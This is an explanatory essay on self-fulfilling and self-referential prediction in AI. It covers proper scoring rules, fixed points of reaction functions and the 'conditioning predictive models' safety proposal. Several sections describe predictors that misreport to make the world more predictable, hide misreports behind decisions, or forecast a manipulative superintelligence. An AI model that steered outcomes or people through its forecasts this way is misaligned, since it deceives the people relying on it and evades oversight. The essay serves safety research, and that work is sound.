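# When a predictive model forecasts itself: how prediction can turn into decision

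## Predictors, conditions and forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictive model, or predictor, takes in some observations and gives probabilities for others, or draws samples according to those probabilities. A weather model uses pressure readings to predict tomorrow's rain. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, uses the words so far to compute how likely each possible continuation is. Usually the forecast doesn't affect what it forecasts. But suppose someone asks a language model what it will say next. If it answers "yes", the answer is correct because "yes" is what it said, and "no" would have been correct for the same reason. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a long proposal for getting useful work out of predictors safely, points out that because any output counts as a valid prediction, it becomes very hard to guarantee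 anything about what the model would do.

Self-prediction means forecasting the output one is about to give, or output that depends on it. It matters for AI safety because one recurring idea in the field, as Heitzig (2026) recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, is to build systems that only predict and never act, in the hope that a system that merely reports its beliefs will not acquire a drive to reshape the world. But when a predictor has several correct answers, it has to settle on one somehow, which looks uncomfortably like making a decision.

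### The camera picture

Hubinger and colleagues take their idea of a predictor from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues. In the report's example, a camera points at a diamond in a vault, and a model forecasts what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens that keeps the image the same, a forecast of the image won't reveal the theft. The model may well represent the theft internally, but it outputs only a forecast of what the camera will show.

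Hubinger and colleagues imagine that the predictor contains something like a Bayesian network, a web of variables linked by probabilities. Some variables stand for parts of the world that nobody observes directly, such as where the thief is, and others describe the camera. A good predictor needs both, since almost any part of the world might one day affect what the camera records. To forecast, the predictor works from the hidden states to images. Conditioning means telling the predictor that certain observations occurred and asking what follows. The predictor first infers which hidden states most probably produced those observations, then uses those states to predict new ones. The inference can reach back in time, since learning that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow makes it very probable that the treasure was there yesterday.

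For a language model, the "camera" is the process that gathers its training text. Things happen, people write about some of them, part of the writing reaches the internet, a program scrapes part of that, filters remove some, and the rest becomes the sequences of text fragments on which the model trains. A prompt sets the condition that this process produced a certain piece of text, and the model continues with what would probably come next. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, can also set a condition. The date is a hidden variable too, because the training text is not in chronological order and the model has to estimate when each piece was written.

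A user can condition only on what the camera could record, and this is the limitation that matters most later in the report. For example, a user can supply an article with "New York Times" at the top, but not the fact that the newspaper published it. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of condition an observation conditional. It constrains the facts only as far as the observation implies them, which depends on what else the model has learned. In their example, a predictor is given the observation that Evan Hubinger, the first author, has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. If it has little other information about him, it might infer that he wanted to be near his family, but if it has learned that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer an earthquake.

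The proposal presents this account of real language models as a hypothesis. It lists alternatives, including that a model is a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator with a repertoire of human characters, or a deceptive agent. The main argument for the predictor view is that what people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a model of the author alone would not predict their writing well. That seems right, but it supports the claim that a capable language model has some model of the world, rather than one with this particular structure.

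### Why a forecaster should be honest

Training or paying a forecaster requires a scoring rule, which turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if the forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Log loss and the Brier score are two common examples, and lower is better for both. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that training also minimises this quantity in current large language models. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

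Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% and is tempted to say 90%. On average the two reports cost:

- Log loss: 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.61 for saying 70%, against 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.76 for saying 90%.
- Brier score: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for saying 70%, against 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 for saying 90%.

If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero when p equals q. The second term measures how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster cannot affect it as long as q does not change with p.

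### Reaction functions and fixed points

Often the forecast itself changes q. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from past share prices and news articles, and whose users ask it for the price of a stock one year from now. If they trade on the answer, they affect the price. If the model forecasts a decline, shareholders sell and the price declines. This happens even though they would all have preferred a rise, because anyone who hears that the price will fall is still better off selling.

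The reaction function f maps an announced forecast p to the probability f(p) that the event has after the announcement. A fixed point, or self-consistent forecast, is a p for which f(p) = p, so the forecast is still correct after everyone has heard it. The number of fixed points depends on the shape of f.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the stock's chance of declining is 30% if the model announces that a decline is impossible and 80% if it announces that one is certain. If the chance rises in a straight line in between, then f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, and 60% is the only forecast that is still correct after the model announces it. In general, there is exactly one such fixed point whenever a shift in p always moves f(p) by at most some fixed fraction of that shift, which in this example is a half.

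Stronger reactions allow several. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Their reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which equals p at 10%, 60% and 90%. These are not equally sturdy. If the newspaper announces 50%, the true chance becomes 47.6%. If it corrects the announcement to 47.6%, the chance drops again, and further corrections take it down towards 10%. Starting from 70% the corrections run the other way, up towards 90%. So 60% is correct only on a knife-edge, while 10% and 90% are both stable and both perfectly accurate. The bank is probably fine, or it is probably finished, depending on what the newspaper printed.

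There may also be no fixed point at all. Suppose that drivers all avoid a road if the forecast chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, and otherwise all take it. The chance of a jam is then 10% after any high forecast and 90% after any low one, so no single forecast is right. If drivers responded gradually as the forecast rose, some forecast would be right. Even with the abrupt switch, a forecaster could toss a coin each morning to choose between announcing 49% and 51%. Jams would follow the first announcement nine times in ten and the second one time in ten, which makes 50% overall and matches the average forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can find randomised forecasts that match outcomes on average, and find them efficiently from data, however abruptly people react. The individual forecasts can still be inaccurate,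 and each morning's number in the traffic example is about 40 points off. Perdomo also notes that forecasts that influence events can be perfectly calibrated, in the sense that predicted and actual frequencies agree, and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

The argument for honesty also fails once forecasts have effects. In the stock example with a single fixed point, announcing the honest 60% earns an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Announcing that a decline is certain raises its chance to 80% and earns 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.20, which is better. The forecast is wrong by 20 points, which adds 0.04 to the score, but it also makes the event easier to predict, which subtracts 0.08. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are reaction functions, even damped ones with a single fixed point, under which some other forecast scores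 better than the honest one. Under fairly mild assumptions about which reaction functions occur, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except for forecasts at the extremes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) proves that, for yes-or-no events whose probability is not 0, 0.5 or 1, penalising the forecaster for misreports that come to light still does not make the honest report the best one.

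### An old worry about social forecasts

Economists and sociologists described most of this long before language models existed. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would lead people to act in ways that changed the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount this argument in *Performative Prediction*, their survey of the modern field. Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", and Heitzig lists both him and Morgenstern among those who doubted that public forecasts of social events could be right. The sociologist Robert Merton coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with an imaginary bank run. He had earlier described the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy",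 where belief in a forecast makes it false.

Two replies appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. They distinguished private predictions, which nobody hears, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can come true even though people react to it. They concluded that a correct public prediction exists whenever the reaction function is continuous and the outcome bounded. Simon's argument can be drawn as a square with the forecast along the bottom, the resulting outcome up the side, and a diagonal on which the two are equal. Because the outcome is bounded, the reaction function stays inside the square, starting on the left edge on or above the diagonal and ending on the right edge on or below it. Because the function is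 continuous, it must meet the diagonal at a fixed point, where the outcome equals the forecast.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that a correct forecast exists, not how to find it, which is the gap that Perdomo's result addresses. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to compute the fixed point, a forecaster would need to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the announcement, and so might never learn the correct forecast. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think social reactions are seldom continuous and that the theorem therefore seldom applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of an economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of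 data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

The economists worried that there might be no correct forecast, so finding even one was good news. Heitzig complains that AI predictors usually have too many to choose from. In one example, a founder asks an AI about her startup's chances, and investors also read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if announced, though the 80% only precariously, and her question gives no reason to choose one over the others.

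A good track record would not reveal that a forecast had helped cause its own outcome. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) defines such prophecies partly by the mistake people make about them, which is to think the belief reflected reality all along when it in fact produced that reality. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* discusses the example of predictive policing. Software forecasts a high crime rate in a district, the police send extra patrols, and they record more crime than they would have without those patrols. The forecast then looks accurate, even if the amount of crime has not changed.

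### The world, another AI, oneself

In all of these examples, the forecast affects the event only because depositors, drivers or police captains hear it and act on it.

A model can forecast another AI without affecting what it forecasts. AI systems now write much of what is online, so a language model that predicts online text is partly predicting them. If an unrelated chatbot wrote the text last year, the forecast can't change it, and the only concern is what kind of author the model is imitating. The situation is more complicated when the other system reads the forecast or tries to anticipate it, or when the two systems are so alike that they would give the same answer. This last case resembles Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice.

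A model can forecast itself even without an audience or a similar model to predict. Language models write long texts by sampling a fragment, adding it to the prompt and continuing from there, so part of what they condition on is their own work. If a model infers that it is the author, the most likely continuation is whatever it would say next. Hubinger and colleagues class this as a minor challenge, arguing that a model that only predicts itself is useless and that developers will have to fix it for commercial reasons anyway. They class predicting other AIs and forecasts that act on the world as major challenges. In terms of the reaction function, though, self-prediction is the extreme case. The probability that the model assigns to saying "yes" is the probability with which it will say "yes", so f(p) = p for every p, and every forecast is a fixed point.

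## Why forecasting oneself can amount to choosing

In the simplest case, a model forecasts that its next word will be A with probability p and B otherwise, and a program then draws the word with those probabilities. A thousand draws would produce about 700 As if p were 0.7 and about 200 if p were 0.2, so the forecasts would look accurate in both cases.

### One word, forecast by its own author

With log loss, the model pays −ln p if the word is A, which happens with probability p, and −ln(1 − p) if the word is B. Its expected loss is therefore

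−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is the entropy of p, the standard measure of how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, it is 0.693 at p = 0.5, 0.325 at p = 0.9, and 0 at p = 0 or p = 1. The expected loss under the Brier score falls in the same order, from 0.25 to 0.09 to 0. A weather forecaster can't change the entropy of the outcome, but a model that forecasts its own next word sets that entropy, and it gets the lowest loss by making itself perfectly predictable.

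Neither score distinguishes certainty about A from certainty about B. A language model picks from tens of thousands of text fragments rather than two words, and its expected loss is zero if it is sure to produce any particular one of them. The same is true of a whole page, whether it is a recipe, a threat or the letter A two thousand times. Something other than accuracy therefore has to determine which text the model produces.

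Small changes to the set-up break the tie in worrying ways. Suppose the Brier score included a one-point bonus whenever the word is A. On a weather question, a bonus for rain wouldn't change the best forecast, because the forecaster can't make it rain, and the rule would still be strictly proper. But a model that forecasts its own word can collect the bonus every time by saying A. In *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld (2022) use an equivalent rule to prove that, for either outcome, some strictly proper rule rewards a forecaster for making that outcome more likely.

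The tie also depends on measuring loss one word at a time. Suppose ten words are equally likely to follow A, while only one can follow B. The lowest expected loss on the second word is then ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, after A and zero after B, so a model that minimised its loss over the whole answer would start with B. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a pure predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction at that point and doesn't use early outputs to make later ones easier to predict.

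The way the program draws the word also matters. Developers often sharpen a model's probabilities with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them, so a word to which the model gives 60% comes up 69% of the time. If the model corrects its forecast to 69%, the word comes up 83% of the time, and further corrections push the forecast toward 100%. This happens even though the corrections serve only to make the forecast accurate and no score rewards certainty. The word the model ends up saying depends on which side of 50% its forecast started.

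An accident of how the model works might settle p. The model might consult a cruder model of itself, which consults a cruder one still, until the crudest makes a guess and all the others copy it, each making a correct forecast. Few people would call that a decision. But p might also be settled by the system's preference for some outcomes over others. Heitzig sees the danger here, because any rule for picking among self-consistent answers leaves discretion that a capable system could learn to use for its own ends. On an ordinary question, a predictor that slants its forecast towards a favourite outcome gets a worse score. When it forecasts itself, it can do this without lowering its score, so training on accuracy would never correct it.

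### People paid to forecast themselves

The same thing can happen to people. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) models workers whom a company pays, under a proper scoring rule, to forecast their own behaviour. In one example, a worker will photograph a place tomorrow, either by day or at night. She expects a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. A daytime photograph is worth 10 to her in sun, 5 under cloud and 0 in rain, while a night photograph is worth 0, 5 and 8 in the same conditions.

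On a cloudy day she has no preference, so she might plan to toss a coin, which makes the chance of a daytime photograph 80%. But if she forecasts 80%, the company will pay her 4.85 for going by day and 1.21 for going at night, so when the cloudy day comes she will skip the coin toss and go by day. The true chance is therefore 90%, and she will earn more by forecasting 90% from the start. Oka and colleagues prove that if the scoring rule is strictly proper, the most profitable forecast is always self-fulfilling in this way, and that under any other rule, some workers' most profitable forecast will not be.

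Her forecast is honest, but the payment for it has changed what she does. If the company doubled the most she can earn for a forecast from 5 to 10, her best plan would be to forecast a daytime photograph with certainty and go out by day even in the rain. This would be worth 18 to her on average, compared with 17.86 for working at night when it rains.

### How a model could come to predict itself

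None of this applies to a language model that assumes it is predicting a stranger's text. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a model might drop that assumption. It might recognize the text as its own, or it might infer that it likely wrote a text of unknown origin. A model has many opportunities to do either, because it writes long texts by continuing its own output.

A good predictor might never detect that it is reading its own text. If a model could detect, while writing, that no human would choose a certain word next, it would have given that word a low probability and probably wouldn't have written it. A model that imitated human text perfectly would leave no clues in its output. The problem arises only if the model recognises its own text more easily than it produces text that passes for human. Hubinger and colleagues think this is likely, because some things are much easier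 to check than to generate.

One example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two unknown primes that a security company published as a challenge. Suppose a model has to continue a document announcing that someone has found the primes. If it can't factor the number, the best it can do is write plausible digits. Once both factors are written, though, it can multiply them and detect the error. The error is evidence about the document's author that the model could not have used while writing the digits.

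This argument is convincing for RSA-2048 but less so for ordinary text. People also publish wrong sums, broken programs and proofs with gaps, so an error alone doesn't show that a machine wrote the text. The model would have to distinguish its own typical errors from those people make. But a long document offers many chances to find such an error, and the model may detect its own style without checking any arithmetic. Hubinger and colleagues also allow that, for some classes of problems, generating a solution may be easier than checking it.

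They suggest that developers could try to keep the model from finding out that it wrote its input. A closely related problem is that a model may realise it is reading a prompt and so predict a longer prompt. For this, they consider using a second model to filter out inputs that look artificial, or attaching dates and web addresses to texts. They doubt that concealment will work in either case, because the model may be able to check something that nobody could fake.

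The other remedy is to let the model detect when it wrote the input, but train it to treat that text like any other. It should predict what would most probably follow if the text had appeared on the internet, rather than what it would write next itself. Both habits give the same predictions on text that other people wrote, so such text can't train the model to use one over the other. Which one it learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to favour some ways of generalising over others. Hubinger and colleagues are quite uncertain which it would be, although they find the intended habit at least plausible for prompts.

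Hubinger and colleagues argue that developers will have to fix the problem anyway, for commercial reasons. This is persuasive when the model produces nonsense. If it filled its pages with one repeated letter, its developers would notice and retrain it. The argument is less persuasive when the model settles p in a way that produces good text. One system might write a sensible answer out of habit, and another because the answer served some purpose of its own, and customers would pay for both. Commercial pressure favors some ways of settling p over others, but it doesn't remove the model's freedom to settle it. Hubinger and colleagues see no such pressure in the cases they consider worse, where a model goes on to predict AI systems in general or takes account of how its forecasts affect the world.

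### When the answer is only part of the cause

Most forecasts that affect events affect them only in part. To get from one extreme to the other, let a coin decide what the model is forecasting. On heads, the event is its own next word, which will be A with the probability p that it has just reported. On tails, the event is something outside its control, with a probability of 40%. The event's overall chance is then

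f(p) = 0.5p + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 + 0.5p.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* models public forecasts with the same kind of mixture, in which a weight sets how far the true chance moves towards the forecast.

The only fixed point is 40%. This is the mirror image of the stock example with its honest forecast of 60%, and honesty fails here too:

| Report | Chance the event then has | Penalty for misreporting | Remaining uncertainty | Expected Brier loss |
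|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 55% | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The loss is 0.20 + 0.1p, which is lowest when the model reports that the event is impossible (p = 0), even though the event then has a 20% chance of happening.

An honest report of 40% gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, because it will lose 0.36 if the event happens and only 0.16 if it doesn't. Lowering the report by one percentage point makes the event half a point less likely, which reduces its expected loss by (0.36 − 0.16) × 0.005 = 0.001. The report is now half a point off, but the penalty for that is 0.005² = 0.000025, one-fortieth of that reduction.

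Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the best-scoring report is almost never honest. The penalty for a small misreport grows with the square of its size, while the benefit of shifting the event's probability grows in proportion to the shift. Some misreport therefore improves the expected score unless, at the honest report, the forecaster happens to have no stake in the outcome or no influence on it. Under the Brier score, the forecaster has no stake only at 50%.

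Treutlein and colleagues compare the forecaster to a trader in a betting market. Suppose a trader holds 40 contracts, each of which pays a dollar if a candidate wins. She buys one more for a cent above its value, which costs her a cent on average. If the purchase encourages other people and raises the candidate's chances by half a percentage point, her 40 contracts gain 20 cents in total. She will keep buying, and the price she is willing to pay will no longer show how likely she thinks the candidate is to win.

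Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper scoring rule can reward an inaccurate report over an accurate one. They start from pure self-prediction, where, under any such rule, some confident report scores better than a given middling one. They then let the outside world influence the outcome slightly, so that the middling report becomes the only fixed point. If this influence is small enough, the scores barely change, and the confident report still scores better even though it is no longer accurate.

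### How wrong the best report can be

The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecast has. Let L be the most that the event's chance can move for each point that the forecast moves, which is 0.5 in the example above. For yes-or-no events, Treutlein and colleagues prove that the best-scoring report is off by at most L/2 under the Brier score and by at most about 0.22L under log loss. Applied to the example, this gives:

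| | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error possible when L is 0.5 | 25 points | 11 points |
| Best report | 0% | 18% |
| Chance the event then has | 20% | 29% |
| Actual error | 20 points | 11 points |

Log loss does better because the penalty is unlimited when a forecaster assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. The error is still as large as the bound allows.

With less influence, the problem shrinks quickly. If the coin in the example picked the model's own word only a quarter of the time, the best report under the Brier score would be 35%, the event's chance would be 38.75%, and the forecaster would gain just 0.00125 over the honest answer. A training process might never pick up such a small advantage. However, the bound on the distance between the best report and the honest fixed point is the bound on the error divided by 1 − L, so it grows without limit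 as the situation approaches pure self-prediction.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and found the best report for 948 of them within the time limit. On average, the reported probabilities were a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true ones and 0.15 from the fixed point. The bounds allowed much larger errors in most cases. Nobody knows what reaction functions look like in practice, so the simulations mainly show that sizeable errors don't require a specially chosen example.

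A better scoring rule could, in theory, solve this for yes-or-no events. Oesterheld and colleagues constructed strictly proper rules that bring the error as close to zero as desired, as long as L has a known limit. Under these rules, the stakes rise exponentially with the forecast. With L at 0.5 and a permitted error of one percentage point, a slight misreport near two-thirds is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near one half. A human expert paid this way would have thousands of dollars at stake on one question and small change on the next, and a model trained this way might never learn to forecast well near 50%. They also proved that any rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary about this much. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can push the error below a certain level, which for small L is roughly proportional to L.

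### Choosing among honest answers

Even a rule that kept every report honest would still give the forecaster an incentive to choose some honest reports over others. Treutlein and colleagues prove this in two steps. Suppose the forecaster reports 60%, a fixed point, and would score at least as well if the event happened as if it didn't. If the event's chance rose to 80% while the report stayed at 60%, the expected score wouldn't fall. If the report then changed to 80% as well, the expected score would rise, because for any given chance, the report that matches it has the highest expected score. So if 80% is also a fixed point, it has a higher expected score than 60%, and so does every other fixed point above 60%. If the forecaster would score better when the event doesn't happen, every fixed point below 60% has a higher expected score instead.

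When a scoring rule treats the two outcomes alike, as log loss and the Brier score do, the more confident self-consistent forecast always scores better. Heitzig's founder has self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% for her startup's success, with expected Brier losses of 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09. A forecaster minimizing this loss would reject 80% but have no preference between 10%, which makes failure very likely, and 90%, which makes success very likely. The exponential rules break this tie because the highest self-consistent forecast always scores best under them. They make the forecaster almost honest by giving it a lasting interest in the event happening.

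In the bank-run example, a forecaster can achieve a lower expected Brier loss than at any of the fixed points. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected loss of 0.09. Announcing that a run is impossible lowers its chance to 8.1% and the loss to 0.081. Announcing that a run is certain raises its chance to 94.6% and lowers the loss to 0.054. A system that chose its forecasts by expected Brier score would therefore tell the newspaper's readers that a run was certain.

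No strictly proper scoring rule gives every honest forecast the same expected score, so none can remove the forecaster's reason to prefer a predictable world. A 2007 theorem by the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery shows that under any such rule, the expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of the event's probability. Its graph curves upwards, so it can't be flat. The same curve that rewards honesty on ordinary questions also gives the forecaster a preference among self-fulfilling answers.

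Treutlein and colleagues conclude from this that a system that optimised for predictability would be dangerous. They argue that the most predictable worlds are ones in which humans are more likely to be dead or under the control of a misaligned AI. This goes far beyond the case of a single yes-or-no question, and they concede that one forecast may not change much, but they suggest that the influence could compound over many. The mathematics supports the direction of the incentive, but how far a predictor could follow it depends on what people do with its answers.

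### Misreports that nobody can check

In the examples so far, a careful observer could have detected the forecaster's errors. If a system gives a 0% chance to an event that happens a fifth of the time, somebody will eventually notice. But forecasts that guide a decision can be wrong without the record showing it.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example adapted from earlier work on decision-making. A manager asks a forecaster how likely each of two plans is to succeed and adopts the one with the higher forecast. The true chances are 50% for the first plan and 25% for the second. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the manager adopts the first plan, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the first plan and the true 25% for the second, the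 manager adopts the second, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. The forecast for the second plan is accurate, and because nobody tries the first plan, nobody finds out that its forecast was false.

The forecaster gains by steering the manager towards the plan whose outcome is easier to predict. Its forecasts don't change either plan's chance of success, only which plan the manager picks. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee correct forecasts in general when forecasts affect decisions this way. If the decision-maker reacts perversely enough, a forecaster may do best by misreporting even the chances for the option that gets chosen. The proof covers a very broad class of reactions, including some that no sensible manager would have. Correct forecasts can still be the forecaster's best choice when the principal restricts how people use them or changes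 what gets scored.

### What the argument assumes

Nearly all of these results describe a forecaster that knows how its report will affect the event and chooses the report with the best expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues state both of these strong assumptions. Training a language model to minimise log loss adjusts its parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss on the training text. This doesn't imply that the finished model predicts the effects of each possible answer and outputs the one with the lowest expected loss.

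*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests three ways in which a predictor might still come to do something like this. Its developers might build in a search over possible predictions, or the model might learn to search during training. A model trained only on historical data might generalise unexpectedly once it is in use and knows that it can influence events. Or developers might produce powerful models by some process other than gradient descent, the usual method of training by small adjustments. Gradient descent can be run without passing any of a prediction's effects back into the model, but another process might not share this property. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training leads to any of these outcomes.

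Pure self-prediction can involve a choice even if the model doesn't maximise its score, because all its answers are accurate and something must settle which one it gives. This is a decision in a worrying sense only if whatever settles it responds to what the answers would bring about, which a default or a random draw doesn't do. Treutlein and colleagues think that a system that picked a fixed point at random might be less dangerous, although it would still have to search for one.

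Another kind of predictor takes the effects of its answer into account but doesn't try to exploit them. It keeps correcting its report to match the event's current chance, like the newspaper that revised its forecast of a bank run. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a process can stop only at a fixed point, so its final answer is honest. The process doesn't compare fixed points by their scores, and where it stops depends on its initial report.

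## The conditioning proposal: ask for human work and keep AI authors out

A predictor that never forecasts its own output doesn't have to choose among many self-fulfilling answers. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want people to ask a predictor only for useful work that humans would produce, and never for what it or another AI would say. In their running example, AI safety research, a user supplies observations that make good research likely, such as the heading of a paper from a strong research group, and the predictor writes what would probably follow. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same problems and remedies to apply to any equally hard task.

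### What the proposal hopes to gain, and what it assumes

A model that only imitates the researchers in its training data can't be expected to do better work than they did. A predictor might, because it can forecast what people who have never existed would do. As a modest condition, Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that mimics one researcher, given that she slept well and is in a good mood. Researchers do much better work on their best days than on their worst, so a long run of good days would already be valuable. A more ambitious condition would be five years of work by a group of highly capable people in perfect circumstances.

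Researchers in a forecast have an easier job than real ones, since they only have to find the answer and someone else can carry it out. A user could even condition on a nuclear war that set civilisation back but left enough safety researchers alive to keep working for a long time, with no risk of anyone building a dangerous AI. The user can apply the forecast findings in the real world, even though they might be useless in the forecast one.

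Hubinger and colleagues also hope that predictors will be easier to train safely. Once a system has a good picture of the world, the goal of predicting well takes little extra to specify, far less than the goal of satisfying human preferences. They argue that training is therefore less likely to produce a system that has other aims and only pretends to predict.

The proposal assumes that developers have a pure, myopic predictor and can condition it on almost any observation, including footage from a camera pointed at a researcher's desk. It also assumes that nobody can read or set the model's latent knowledge, meaning what it represents only internally, like the theft in the vault example. Developers therefore can't directly impose the condition that no other AI exists, and most of the difficulties follow from that.

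### Getting research instead of talk about research

Hubinger and colleagues tried the idea on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend). It wrote that there was no single solution and described what one might involve. This was quite a good forecast, since a page with that title would probably have contained nothing better. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, after a research organisation that works on alignment, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. But this only shows that the model predicted such a report would claim a solution. The user can't tell whether the text is the model's best attempt at one.

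A user might request an article from 2050 to get better research. The model has only seen text from the past, so it may treat the article as one written today with a false date. In informal tests, a version of GPT-3.5 often labelled newspaper extracts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, but labelled the same extracts authentic when they had earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, and the model could label an article inauthentic with the date 2050 but authentic with the date 2100. It also labelled a report of snow in New York in July authentic. Hubinger and colleagues took these results as weak evidence that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

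They suggest two ways to get real forecasts. Developers could train the model on text in chronological order, so that every training step is a forecast of something later. Or they could label each training text with its true date and web address, and supply a future date and a reliable address when they want a forecast. Specifying more observations also helps. A textbook that appears to solve alignment could be an April Fools' joke, but this is less likely if it is still online weeks later and experts have published detailed reviews of it.

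Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether users should ask about the future or about a different version of the present. The future may contain powerful AI systems whose output nobody should read. An outstanding result today is so unlikely that the predictor may attribute it to a strange cause, such as a hidden AI.

### How an AI author gets in

A predictor can start forecasting an AI author without being told that an AI is writing. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI", and it produced a bland article about jobs and misuse that ended by naming "an AI writer" as its author. When they asked for the author right after the heading, with no article in between, the model produced "Sophia". Something about the finished article, or the later position of the byline, apparently changed the prediction. OpenAI had also fine-tuned this model to follow instructions, which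 may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI. The sample is old and a single example proves little, but it illustrates how a model's own text can lead it to predict a machine author.

This inference is likely to become more common as AI improves, because AI systems write a growing share of online text and because the quality of a piece of work is evidence about who produced it. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players in 1990 and from a computer in 2022. By late 2026 the same inference holds for research mathematics, where AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

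A user who asks for better work also makes it more likely that the predicted author is an AI. This would be harmless if the AI were trustworthy, but the predictor might forecast a malign superintelligence, a system far more capable than people and hostile to their interests. Such a system could publish a "solution" to alignment designed to manipulate its readers, including people who see it early through a predictor's forecast. The predictor could forecast such a system without any examples in its training data, as long as it can infer that one could exist and might behave this way.

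Hubinger and colleagues argue that the predictor need not be superintelligent either, since it would be unwise to trust even a human researcher's best attempt to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. That is a good reason not to follow any advice in the text, but it doesn't show that reading it would be a disaster. For most of their analysis, they nevertheless make the cautious assumption that reading such text would always be fatal. They also consider that an early predictor's poor imitation of a deceptive AI might serve as a useful warning.

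This problem could make the proposal pointless. Forecasts of the future are safe if malign AI is unlikely to appear, but in that case people were probably going to be safe anyway. The forecasts become dangerous when malign AI is likely, which is also when people need them. Conditioning reduces the risk only if users can find conditions that separate human authors from AI ones.

### The floor under unlikely requests

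Bayes' rule shows how far a user can go. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor initially gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the existence of a malign AI that can fake any observation. The user then sets a condition that people would meet 1 time in 1,000 if there were no such AI. The predictor compares two explanations:

- A malign AI exists and faked the observation: 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001.
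- No such AI exists and people did it: 0.9999 × 0.001, or about 0.001.

The AI's share is 0.0001 / 0.0011, or about 9%. If people would meet the condition only 1 time in 1,000,000, its share is about 99%. The last column of the table shows what happens if the AI would produce the required observation only one time in ten.

| Chance that people would meet the condition | AI author, if it always fakes the observation | AI author, if it does so one time in ten |
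|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 91% |

Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a floor. Once a condition is less likely than the malign AI itself, the user should expect to read the AI's output. They grant that a real AI would not know every condition users might set, which lowers the floor, as in the last column. The predictor might also find a more innocent explanation, for example that alignment research is further along in the world the user is asking about.

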